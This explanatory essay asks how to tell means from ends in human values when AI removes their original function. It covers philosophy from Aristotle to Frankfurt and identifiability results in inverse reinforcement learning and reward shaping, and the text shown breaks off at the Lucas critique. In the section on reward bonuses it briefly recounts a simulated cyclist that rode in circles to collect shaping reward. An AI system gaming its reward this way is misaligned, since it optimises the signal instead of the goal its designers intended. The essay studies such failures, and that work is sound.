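# Telling instrumental from terminal human values when AI removes their original function

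## The question and the terms it needs

A woman takes a warehouse job because it pays for her food. Suppose free food then starts to arrive at her door every week, whether she works or not. She might quit, or she might stay because she likes the people on her shift, takes pride in being fast, or cannot picture a week without the place. We could not tell which from her earlier attendance, because in all of these cases she would have turned up at six in the morning while her food depended on it.

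People do many of the things they care about, such as saving, competing, keeping promises and being useful, partly because they have to and perhaps partly because they would want to anyway. The difference between these reasons matters in practice when AI systems learn what people want by watching their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes it and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. If a pill then provided all the health benefits of vegetables, the Alice who likes them would keep eating them, while the Alice who dislikes them might never eat them again. An assistant that wrongly assumed the second Alice liked vegetables could have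 served her tolerably well until the pill became available.

### Means and ends

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because it leads to something else they value. Philosophers draw finer distinctions among terminal values, but these definitions are enough to start with.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction with a planned shopping trip. Someone wants chocolate, so they pocket their car keys to drive to the supermarket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. They take the keys back out and order a chocolate pizza instead. They still want chocolate, but they no longer want the keys, the car or the drive, which they wanted only as a way to get it.

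A person can value something for its own sake and still give it up for something that matters more. Yudkowsky imagines a man who would give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia, but then learns that her recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would withhold the drug and grieve. Her life would still be a terminal value for him, but other terminal values would outweigh it. The warehouse worker could likewise love her job for itself and still leave it to look after a sick child, so her leaving would not prove that the job was only a means.

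Instrumental values also depend on beliefs about facts. If the brother came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from his sister, but his wish that she live would not change. Likewise, if the worker doubts that the free food will last, she still has a reason to keep her job as a way of getting food.

Some people object that every terminal value is really a desire for a feeling, so a mother helps her son because his welfare makes her happy. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She chose a future in which he is alive and she has no feelings at all. Someone who rejects the objection can allow that the worker wants to be useful, while someone who accepts it will think she wants only to feel useful and that anything producing that feeling could replace her job.

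Real motives are rarely as clear as in the chocolate example. People use the same word, "want", for the penicillin and for the sister's life. Yudkowsky suspects that the brain hardly marks the difference either, and that people do not store the history of how they acquired each value. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Terminal Value* goes further and calls it doubtful that humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. In its example, a student works for good grades to get a job, so the grades are the means and the job is the end. But most people want a job for the sake of something further. A value can also be both instrumental and terminal. A worker may need the wage and enjoy the work, and never have had occasion to find out how much each matters to her.

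### Origin, use and attitude

People easily confuse three questions about a value: why it arose, what it does now, and whether the person holds it for its own sake. The Alignment Forum entry lists friendship among the values that evolution produced because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. This is friendship's original function, meaning the need the value served when it arose. Today, a man's friends drive him to the airport and tell him about job openings. He holds these friendships as ends, because he doesn't think of his genes when he calls his friends, and he would refuse a taxi account and a recruitment agent if accepting them meant never seeing his friends again.

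Those answers could have differed in another way. A salesman who cultivates friends for the commissions has the same evolved disposition and gets similar favours out of it, but he will let the friends go when he retires. So it is a mistake to argue that affection is "really" a reproductive strategy because evolution favoured it, or that someone must keep up a friendship for its benefits just because it has them.

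A value's original function can come from evolution, the history of a society, or a single life. A farming people may come to prize thrift after bad harvests, and a child from a poor home may learn never to waste food. AI can meet the needs behind such values by other means, so that meeting them no longer depends on people holding the values. Someone who held a value only to meet such a need then has no reason left to hold it, but someone who has come to hold it for its own sake still has the same reason as before.

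### The formal vocabulary

Researchers who want machines to learn what people value borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. These terms all apply to the warehouse.

The environment is the set of rules that determine which actions lead to which outcomes. For the worker, a shift earns a wage that buys food, while a week at home leaves the cupboard empty. A policy is the probability with which a person or system takes each action in each situation. On a weekday when she is well, the worker might go in nineteen times out of twenty. An observer can learn her policy precisely by watching her for years without learning anything else about her.

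A reward function is a formal stand-in for terminal values. It assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is in itself. For the worker, eating might get a high number and lifting boxes a number slightly below zero. A value function gives the total reward she can expect from a state onward, so it combines how good the state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching later rewards. Standing at the warehouse gate may have no reward in itself, but its value is high because the work will pay for a week of dinners. The names are confusing because the reward function, not the value function, represents what a person values for its own sake.

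People's choices tend to reflect a mixture of instrumental and terminal values. Marklund and colleagues point out that someone choosing between two cars considers how well each will age, and so responds to rewards that are still years away.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible in a given environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The learner needs some knowledge of the environment and some assumption about how well people's choices serve their ends. Even with both, it could explain the worker's attendance by a liking for food or by a liking for warehouses, and exact figures for her wage and appetite would not settle which explanation is right.

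### What can happen to a value when the need goes

Removing a necessity changes the environment. The rule "no shift, no food" becomes "food either way". The worker's reward function stays the same, at least at first. Her value function at the warehouse gate falls because dinner no longer depends on her being there, and how far it falls depends on what else she was getting from the job. To predict her policy in this new environment, where nobody has yet watched her, an observer needs her reward function, which her old behaviour left uncertain. Terminal values can also change, so a description of her that was right on the day the food arrived may be wrong ten years later.

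Her attachment to work could go in any of these directions:

- It stops at once. She resigns, much as the driver took the keys back out.
- It fades slowly. She drops to four days a week, then two, and after some years no longer thinks of herself as someone who works there.
- It continues unchanged. She is at the gate at six for as long as the warehouse will have her.
- It attaches to a new object. She leaves, takes over the accounts of a local football club, and is as punctual and as proud about those as she ever was about the boxes.

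Each of these patterns of behaviour has more than one possible explanation. We would expect her to stop immediately if the work were purely a means, but she may also have given up something she loved for something she loved more. If she stops gradually, the habit could be wearing off, or she could be growing more confident that the food will keep coming. If she carries on as before, the work may be an end for her, or still a means to things that free food does not supply, such as company or standing among her neighbours. A move to the football club suggests that she valued something broader than the job, perhaps being relied on, and that the warehouse was one place to find it.

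### Keynes's version of the question

The economist John Maynard Keynes asked this question about a whole society in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. If there were no major wars and little population growth, the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would by then be solved or nearly solved. But evolution had shaped human impulses for that struggle, and Keynes thought "with dread" of ordinary people having to discard, within a few decades, habits bred into them over countless generations.

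His clearest example is money. He distinguished the love of money as a means to the enjoyments of life from the love of money as a possession, and expected that people would one day regard the love of possession as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". For two hundred years, he wrote, people had praised distasteful qualities as virtues because avarice and precaution helped capital accumulate. If he was right, necessity affects what people say they value as well as what they do, so a system that learned values from sermons and advice columns would have much the same problem as one that learned them from attendance records.

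Keynes describes each of the possible fates in his essay. He expected that people would be free "to discard" customs about wealth that they keep up only for their usefulness. The wish to work, which he called "the old Adam", would linger for many ages, though he guessed that three hours a day would satisfy it. Some people would go on chasing wealth blindly unless they found "some plausible substitute".

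He also described a group who fit less neatly, the many well-off wives in England and the United States whose wealth had relieved them of their household tasks. Once they no longer had to cook, clean and mend, they did not find it amusing enough to do anyway, but they found nothing else more amusing. Keynes spoke of nervous breakdown among them. The housework had apparently been a means, but losing it still did harm.

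The essay rests on little evidence. Keynes relied on his impressions of the idle rich, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously" at living without economic need, and he trusted that everyone else would do better with a little practice. When he called the love of money a sickness, he was judging which ends deserve respect, not predicting which will last. He did see one large limit to his forecast. Abundance can satisfy absolute needs, such as hunger, but he allowed that relative needs, which consist in wanting to be above other people, may be insatiable. Someone who works to stay ahead of the neighbours would still have that reason to work if food were free.

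Keynes expected technical progress and compound interest to bring the change about, and AI may now do part of it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent did at least as well as the paid professional on 2.5% of them. By November 2026 the best score had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's model page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. But most people still depend on what they earn, and the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs (UN DESA, 2025) reports that in countries with high poverty, most workers cannot afford to stay unemployed.

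## What makes a value basic and what makes it derived

A student may want good grades to get a job, the job for money, and the money for something else. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that such chains must stop. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he wrote, the chain would go on without limit and desire would be "empty and futile". On this view, a basic value is the end of a chain, and the derived values leading up to it get their worth from it.

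### Where the chains stop

A person can want one thing "for the sake of" another in more than one way. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) imagines waking up with a wish to run two miles. He might want to run for his health, which running would bring about. He might instead want some aerobic exercise, in which case the run would be the exercise rather than a cause of it, and a stationary bicycle might do as well. Or he might just want to be out running. One run can satisfy all of these wishes.

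Aristotle seems to conclude that we want everything else for the sake of a single end, the best good. Several commentators, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, accused him of a logical error. Every chain of wants could have an end without all the chains having the same end, just as every child has a mother but not all children have the same mother.

Peter Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, defends Aristotle against this charge. On Vranas's reading, Aristotle assumes that there is some end for the sake of which we pursue everything, and that there is some end we do not pursue for the sake of anything else. Call the first end *a*. We pursue every other end for the sake of *a*, so *a* must be the only end we do not pursue for the sake of anything else.

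The proof is valid, but anyone who doubts that all chains meet will reject its premise. Aristotle gave that premise some support by arguing that bridle-making serves horsemanship, horsemanship serves generalship, and political science directs them all. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* gives a more modest reading, in which each branching tree of activities has one highest good but there may be several trees.

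Vranas also finds a gap that many commentators had missed. A finite chain has no last member if it forms a circle. For example, someone might work to eat, eat to stay strong, and stay strong to work. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe object that a person in such a circle could get everything she desires and still get nothing she really wants. Vranas replies that she might also want something in the circle for itself, for instance because she likes her dinner. Aristotle allowed for such double motives when he said that we choose honour, pleasure, understanding and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness.

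So the regress gives us reason to think that people want something for its own sake, but it doesn't show what those things are or how many there are. If happiness were the only one, anything that produced as much happiness could replace work, thrift or a friend. If there are several, a replacement that provided only one of them would leave people without the others.

### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for which things are good as ends. As *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) describes it, the test is to imagine a thing alone in a universe and ask whether it would still have value. A banknote would lose its value as money because nobody could spend it. A moment of pleasure might still be good, although somebody would have to be there to feel it. Moore thought a beautiful world would be better than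 an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either.

The isolation test removes too much. It is meant to strip away a thing's consequences, so that we don't mistake its usefulness for its worth, but it also strips away the thing's surroundings. Honesty is hard to picture without anyone to be honest to. If we imagine two friends in an otherwise empty universe, we have to decide whether to include their childhoods. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley pointed out that the Post Office could destroy the value of a rare stamp by printing a few hundred million copies, without altering the stamp itself. He concluded that nobody values the stamp for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, object that he simply assumed that what we value for its own sake must keep its value when its surroundings change.

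A milder test removes only the consequences of the thing valued. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, suggests imagining a rare rodent species that affects nothing else. Someone who would still regret its extinction cares about biodiversity itself, while someone who would not was probably concerned with its benefits, such as medicines and stable ecosystems. The free food at the warehouse worker's door is the same kind of test, because she keeps the shift, the colleagues and the boxes but no longer needs them to eat.

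Moore wanted to know what is good, while the observer needs to know what the worker values. The answers can differ, because a man can treasure a lucky coin for its own sake whether or not the coin is good in itself.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers often treat two distinctions as one. The first is between ends and means, which she calls final and instrumental goods. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their goodness in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from another source. Korsgaard thought that a thing could be good as an end and still owe its goodness to something else, whereas Moore held that anything good as an end must be good in itself.

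Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not accept a plastic parka instead, even a warmer one. They list the coat with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. Yet if people did not feel the cold, nobody would have thought of coats. Korsgaard says that people can want such a coat partly for its own sake, on the condition that it is useful, and she says the same of handsome china and enamelled frying pans.

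She warned that confusing the contrasts leads to a bad argument about pleasure. Chess may be good only because people enjoy it, but players can still want to play chess and nothing else, even though they would stop if it ceased to be fun. Someone who confuses the contrasts will wrongly infer from the role of enjoyment that players use chess as a means to pleasure and would be just as satisfied with any other source of the same pleasure.

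Korsgaard traced the goodness of our ends to the people who rationally choose them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this does not yet show that people can value a thing for its own sake because of its relations to other things. In their view, the "source" of a thing's value can mean either the features that make it valuable or whatever makes those features matter. A chess move, for example, is legal because of where the pieces stand, but the positions matter only because people have agreed on the rules. Similarly, a woman may love a song for its melody, which belongs to the song itself, even if, as some philosophers hold, the song has value only because people love it. To support Korsgaard's conclusion, we need cases in which a thing's relations to other things are the reason people value it.

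### The dress and the pen

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of Princess Diana's dress, which its admirers value because it belonged to her, so an identical copy would not do. One objection is that the admirers want the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress without being what valuing it consists in. They compare the dress to a wilderness untouched by humans, which we can still value even if we could never visit it.

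Shelly Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argued that a thing's worth as an end might depend partly on its usefulness. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan suggests that we might reasonably value it for its own sake now because of what it once did.

Mink coats might lose their appeal in a world where nobody felt cold, because their appeal depends on coats being useful now. Lincoln's pen would keep its value even if nobody wrote with it again, because people value it for the proclamation he signed with it. Human habits can follow either pattern. A man who saves string because his grandmother got the family through bad years that way will probably still save it when string is free. A man who is proud of growing the food his children eat may lose interest in the vegetable patch once they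 no longer depend on it.

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Miles Tucker denies that any of these objects can have final value. If the pen matters because it was useful, and it was useful because freeing people was good, then its value comes from the value of something else. He similarly argues that the dress would not have the value it does if Diana had been a villain. He thinks such objects have sentimental value, which he treats as a separate kind of value.

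Part of the dispute is about what "for its own sake" requires. Tenen points out that people cherish a family heirloom in a way they do not cherish a digital photograph, although both remind them of the same relative. He wants a definition that does not decide in advance whether they value the heirloom for its own sake. On his account, when someone values a thing for the sake of something else, her reasons come from wanting it to contribute to that other thing. An heirloom's owner may have no such desire. Whether Tucker would call her attachment final or sentimental hardly matters for predicting what she will do, because either way she may keep the heirloom after it stops being useful.

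### Terminal values that depend on a condition

If Korsgaard and Kagan are right, a terminal value can lapse even though it was never instrumental. Suppose a warehouse worker packs medicine for an island and takes pride in the work because people there depend on her. Then a machine takes over the deliveries. The company offers to keep her on at the same pay, packing boxes that nobody needs, and she resigns.

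She valued packing for its own sake, on the condition that somebody needed it. Her pay has not changed, and if she had cared only about the islanders' health she would have welcomed the machine, yet she feels that she has lost something. Her reward function could be the same as before, with a high number for packing medicine that people need and nothing for packing boxes that they don't. The environment has changed so that she can no longer earn the high number.

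One way to tell such a value from an instrumental one is to offer a substitute, as with the mink coat and the parka. If a person wants something only as a means, another means to the same end should satisfy her. The method has exceptions. Tenen describes Candace, who loses a ring that her partner inherited from a grandmother. Candace cares about the ring only because holding it makes her partner happy, yet no other ring will do. A person might also value a pleasure for its own sake and happily accept another just like it.

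Someone could also say that the worker has an unconditional value after all, namely being needed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a similar argument about the dress that Diana wore. Its proponents say that the value really belongs to a state of affairs, such as the dress's continued existence. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this gets the order backwards, since we care whether the dress exists because we value the dress. They suspect the argument appeals to people who think the right response to value is always to bring about more of it. Often the right response is to cherish or protect a particular thing.

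The two descriptions of the worker lead to different predictions. If she wants to be needed, she will probably look for other people who need her, perhaps at the football club. If she loved this job on the condition that it was needed, she may simply miss it. Researchers who write a reward function for her have to decide which description they mean.

### Doubts about the distinction

The philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that ends are fixed and means merely serve them. He argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people form an end to deal with a present difficulty and revise it as they learn what reaching it involves. Once they reach it, it becomes a condition for whatever they do next. He took an example from Charles Lamb's comic essay on roast pork, in which villagers discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey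 thought this is absurd only because the worth of an end depends on the means used to reach it.

A defender of the distinction can reply that the villagers also want somewhere to live, so their method is absurd because it sacrifices one end to another. But this doesn't answer Dewey's point about revision. If he is right, the worker may not yet have settled what she will want when food is free, and nobody could infer it from her present values, even if they knew those values perfectly.

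The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a similar doubt with an analogy to genes. No genes are terminal, meaning that evolution passes them on for their own sake, rather than instrumental, meaning that they help an organism reproduce. The genes for chlorophyll in plants can look terminal because they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. But genes like these arose early, others evolved to fit them, and replacing them would now break too much. Ngo thinks human values grow similarly. People start with a few values, develop strategies for serving them, and build further strategies on those until the older ones are hard to remove. He would describe a person's goals by how much power they have over other goals and how easily they can be replaced, without calling any terminal.

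This suggests that a value may survive the loss of its original function because other things have come to depend on it. The worker's sleep, friendships and opinion of herself may all have formed around the early shift, and she could need years to rearrange them. However, the comparison does not fully explain human values. Plenty of people work for decades in jobs they never come to love, and some love the sea the first time they see it, before anything in their lives depends on it.

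In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009, first published in 1992), Harry Frankfurt argues that having final ends is itself useful, which also blurs the line between basic and derived values. Without anything to care about for its own sake, a person would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and would be bored. Frankfurt also thought that people need useful work, so working towards an end can matter to them for its own sake as well as for its result. The puzzle is that someone who takes up an end because she needs something to care about seems to be using it as a means to escape boredom.

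### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Schmidtz answers this puzzle by separating a person's reasons for adopting an end from her later reasons for pursuing it. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants a career but doesn't know what to do with her life, and she settles on surgery. Her choice fulfills the goal of finding a career, so she no longer has that goal to pursue, and she may come to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls Kate's goal of finding a career a maieutic end, after the Greek for midwifery, because people achieve such a goal by giving birth to other ends.

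If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to operate once she stopped caring about prestige. But a surgeon who operates for the sake of operating still has a reason to do it, even if she no longer wants what she wanted at seventeen. Schmidtz makes the same point about his own writing. He may have cultivated a love of it partly because it would help him get a university job, but he thinks he could still want to write after he retires.

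Schmidtz admits that a definition can't establish how often this happens. Some people keep pursuing a career for the reasons that first led them to it, so we have to find out about each person. He also expects the search for new ends to become more urgent as life gets easier. People who struggle to feed their children have no time to ask what they are living for, he writes, but the question becomes pressing when survival no longer keeps them busy. The well-off wives Keynes described, who had lost their housework and found nothing they liked better, seem to have been in this position.

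The same reply works in part against Ngo. A value's history and how much now depends on it may explain why a person has it and why it would be hard to give up. But she may still hold it for its own sake or for something else, and a change in her beliefs can often show which, as with the brother's penicillin. The reply is weaker against Dewey, because it separates a person's means from her ends at a particular time, and her ends may be different a few years later.

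The table applies the accounts to four values. Most of the entries extend an account to a case that its author did not discuss.

| Account | Money | Work | Honesty | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | A means to other things | Usually a link in a chain, but can be an end as well | Chosen for itself, as a virtue, and for happiness | Can be chosen for itself and for happiness |
| Moore | Worthless alone in a universe | Good only if the activity is good without its product | Hard to test with nobody to be honest to | Passes only if we imagine both friends and enough of their past |
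| Korsgaard | Usually a means, though a handsome gold coin could be an end while it still buys things | Can be an end on the condition that it is useful | Can be an end even if it matters only among people who rely on each other | An end, even though its goodness depends on the friends' interest in each other |
| Kagan | A first wage may be worth framing because of what it made possible | An old trade may be worth keeping up because of what it once achieved | May be worth more as an end because it lets people trust each other | May be worth more as an end because the friends once got each other through something |
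| Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen | A banknote can be precious because of who carried it | A job can be precious because it was a parent's | Calls for telling the truth oneself, not for producing as much truth-telling as possible | Calls for loyalty to this friend, not for having more friends |
| Dewey | People revise what they want it for as they earn and spend it | The aim and the method change together | People revise their standards as they see what honesty leads to | Friends form new aims through what they do together |
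| Frankfurt | Cannot give a life direction if it is only a means | Useful work can matter for itself because people need something useful to do | Caring about it for itself can give a life direction | Caring about a friend for the friend's sake also benefits the person who cares |
| Ngo | Hard to stop caring about while many plans depend on it | Persists if habits, status and company have grown up around it | Hard to give up if every relationship relies on it | Persists if other parts of life have grown up around it |

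## Why choices made in one environment cannot separate means from ends

Defining terminal values does not show which of the warehouse worker's values are terminal, and neither would watching her for longer in the same environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of how a person behaves in one environment leaves her reward function undetermined. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would not single out one reward function. They also showed that the missing information is exactly how useful each situation is to her for reaching later rewards.

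### The worker's day as a decision process

The proof uses the Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who makes one choice after another. At each step the person is in a state s and takes an action a. The transition probability T(s'|s,a) is the chance that she will be in state s' next. These probabilities make up the environment, and f(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies each reward once for every step she has to wait for it.

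We can describe the worker with three states: a morning, an evening with food in the cupboard, and an evening without. In the morning she chooses either to work, which leads to an evening with food, or to rest, which leads to an evening without. She has no choice to make in the evening, and both evenings lead back to morning.

Someone who always took the best action would do the same thing every morning. Real people vary, so Cao and colleagues assume a softmax policy, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. Let V be her value function, and let Q(s,a) be the total she can expect if she takes action a now and goes on choosing in her usual way:

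Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The sum runs over the possible next states. Her policy is then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to her. The number λ sets how random she is. If it is large, she chooses almost evenly, and if it is close to zero, she nearly always takes the best action. The same policy results if she maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. The usual measure of that variety is entropy, so researchers call the policy entropy-regularised. Her value function includes the bonus and works out as V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

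For a choice between two actions with λ = 1, this means that the log-odds of working equal Q for working minus Q for resting. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that she works to the chance that she rests.

### Two explanations of one attendance record

Suppose she works on 88% of mornings. The odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. So working is better for her than resting by about 2, counting everything that follows from it. Her attendance determines this total but not how it divides up.

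In explanation A, work itself is 1 worse than rest, but the food it secures is worth 3 to her when she chooses in the morning. In explanation B, work itself is 2 better than rest and the food adds nothing, perhaps because her sister would feed her anyway. Both explanations give a log-odds of 2, so they predict the same attendance every morning as long as food depends on work.

Now food arrives whether she works or not. It adds the same value to working and resting, so it no longer affects her choice. Under A, the log-odds of working fall to −1 and she works on 27% of mornings. Under B, they stay at 2 and she works on 88%.

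A and B are only two of the possibilities. If the food accounts for x of the original log-odds of 2, the log-odds after the change will be 2 − x. Her past attendance doesn't limit x, so it is compatible with any later rate between 0 and 100%. An observer might try to avoid the problem by assuming that work and rest are equally pleasant in themselves, which amounts to setting x at 2 and predicting a rate of 50%.

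### The theorem behind the example

The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Given the formula for V, we can rewrite the softmax policy as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms, writing out Q and rearranging gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') + V(s)

Anyone who knew the policy, the transitions and the value function could therefore calculate the reward function. The observer can learn the policy and the transitions by watching, but not the value function. In their Theorem 1, Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can take its place. For each choice of v, the formula

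f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

gives exactly one reward function under which the person would have v as her value function and would behave just as the observer saw her behave.

We can check this by substituting the new f into the equation for Q and supposing that V equals v. The terms for the next states cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for V gives v(s) plus λ times the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is 1, and its logarithm is zero, so the result is v(s). Cao and colleagues also rule out any other solution. At the state where a rival solution falls furthest below v, the shortfall can be at most γ times itself because of discounting, so it must be zero. The same argument rules out a rival that rises above v.

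Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, which are the values of v for the n states. The worker's day has four rewards (for working, for resting and for each kind of evening) and only one independent probability, so three numbers are free for her three states. Explanations A and B differ only in the v of an evening with food, which is higher under A.

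Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume the person is myopic, meaning that she gives no thought to the future. This is equivalent to making v the same in every state. Such a method would attribute the worker's whole 2 to work itself and arrive at explanation B, whether or not B was true.

The softmax assumption actually helps the observer. If the worker always took the best action, we would learn only that work was better, and not by how much. A reward of zero for everything would also fit, since every action would then be equally good. Her occasional mornings off are what reveal the size of the difference. (Real people depart from the softmax model in ways that bring further trouble.)

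One environment can be enough if the observer knows when it will end. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, when the person has a fixed number of steps left, her rewards stay the same throughout and the observer knows what her final state is worth to her. Her actions must also have enough effect on where she spends her time. The worker's last morning before she moves abroad shows why a deadline helps. If she will never open that cupboard again, food no longer counts, and she will work with a probability of 27% under A and 88% under B. But the observer would need many last mornings to estimate the probability, and people often treat a last day differently, so she may go in just to say goodbye.

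### Bonuses that leave behaviour unchanged

Something similar to the freedom in the theorem appears in the training of AI systems, where engineers often add bonuses to a reward function to guide a system towards its goal. These bonuses can cause behaviour the engineers did not intend. Klassen's (2016) slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

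Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem, now known as potential shaping. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the system moves from s to s'. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero, so riding in circles earns nothing extra.

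Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q gives the equation for the same problem with the bonuses included. The bonuses therefore lower every action's Q in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The differences between actions stay the same, so the best action and the softmax probabilities do too. The argument works for any transition probabilities, so potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added bonus can guarantee this for optimal policies unless the engineer knows more about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar invariance in 1975, and the 1999 paper added the partial converse.

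We can turn explanation A into explanation B by potential shaping. We assign a potential of 3/γ to an evening with food and zero to the other two states. Arriving at an evening with food then earns a bonus of γ × 3/γ = 3, and leaving it costs 3/γ, which cancels the reward of the dinner. As long as only work leads to food, work is therefore worth 2 more than rest, and dinner is worth nothing.

Shaping is harmless in every environment, yet A and B disagree once the food is free because of what the learner attached the bonus to. Suppose the bonus belongs to the transition, so that the worker earns 3 for arriving at a full cupboard by any route. When the food is free, resting earns the bonus too. Working then totals 2 and resting totals 3, so the log-odds of working are −1 and she works on 27% of mornings, just as under A. But a reward function of the form f(s,a) cannot depend on the next state.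 The learner has to average the bonus over the next states, using the old transition probabilities, and credit the result to the action. In the old environment work always led to food, so work gets the 3 and rest gets nothing. That credit stays with work when the environment changes, so the learner predicts that she works on 88% of mornings.

### How much ambiguity a task can tolerate

An observer who confuses A with B may never be harmed by the mistake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general way to tell when the confusion matters. It sorts all possible reward functions into groups in two ways. Two reward functions share a data group if they would produce the same data, so no amount of that data can tell them apart. These groups represent the ambiguity of the data source. Two reward functions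 share a task group if they would give the same answer to the task at hand, and these groups represent the ambiguity the task can tolerate. The data are good enough for the task if any two reward functions that share a data group also share a task group.

The worker's attendance puts A and B in the same data group. They are also in the same task group for a manager drawing up next month's rota under the old conditions, because both imply that she will turn up on 88% of mornings. They are in different task groups for someone planning for the arrival of free food. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between imitating a person and understanding her. An imitator can use any reward function that helps to reproduce her behaviour, but someone who wants to know her preferences needs the right one.

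Skalse and colleagues use the same method to compare data sources, and find that watching someone who always takes the best action leaves more ambiguity than almost any other source they consider. Watching someone with a softmax policy leaves less, but still can't reveal potential shaping. Another common source is a person's comparisons between sequences of events. If the worker compared whole futures, each beginning on the same morning, her answers would be the same under A and B, because she would be choosing between work followed by dinner and rest followed by hunger, as she already does every day.

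Comparisons between short fragments of behavior can reveal more. Asked to choose between a morning of lifting boxes and a morning of rest, with nothing to follow either, she would tend to pick rest under A and boxes under B. In theory, such comparisons remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Occasional "wrong" answers help because their frequency indicates how much more she values one option than the other. Picking rest 60% of the time implies a small difference and 99% a large one, whereas perfectly consistent answers would give only a ranking. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of her mistakes, and on unlimited data.

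Even fragment comparisons do not show how the worker values events that were impossible in the old environment if they cover only events that could happen there. Before the free food, she never rested all day and then found the cupboard full. She might enjoy a dinner she had not earned as much as any other, or she might find it humiliating. Explanations A and B both assume that she does not care where her food comes from, but her past behaviour gives no evidence for that.

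Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the action, and we then change what some actions lead to. Whatever rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function will produce them and still fit all the old behaviour perfectly. The result is strong partly because it allows so many reward functions. An observer who assumes that dinner has the same value however it arrived can rule most of them out, but that assumption does not come from the data. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. In a fixed environment, however, most sources seem to leave much the same ambiguity, so Skalse and colleagues suggest watching people in several environments instead.

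### What economists can still predict

Economists met a version of this problem when they tried to forecast the effects of government policies. Their equations, fitted to past data, predicted spending and investment well over the next few months, and they used the same equations to predict what a new policy would do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that the equations describe people's decision rules, and that people change those rules when the government changes their circumstances.

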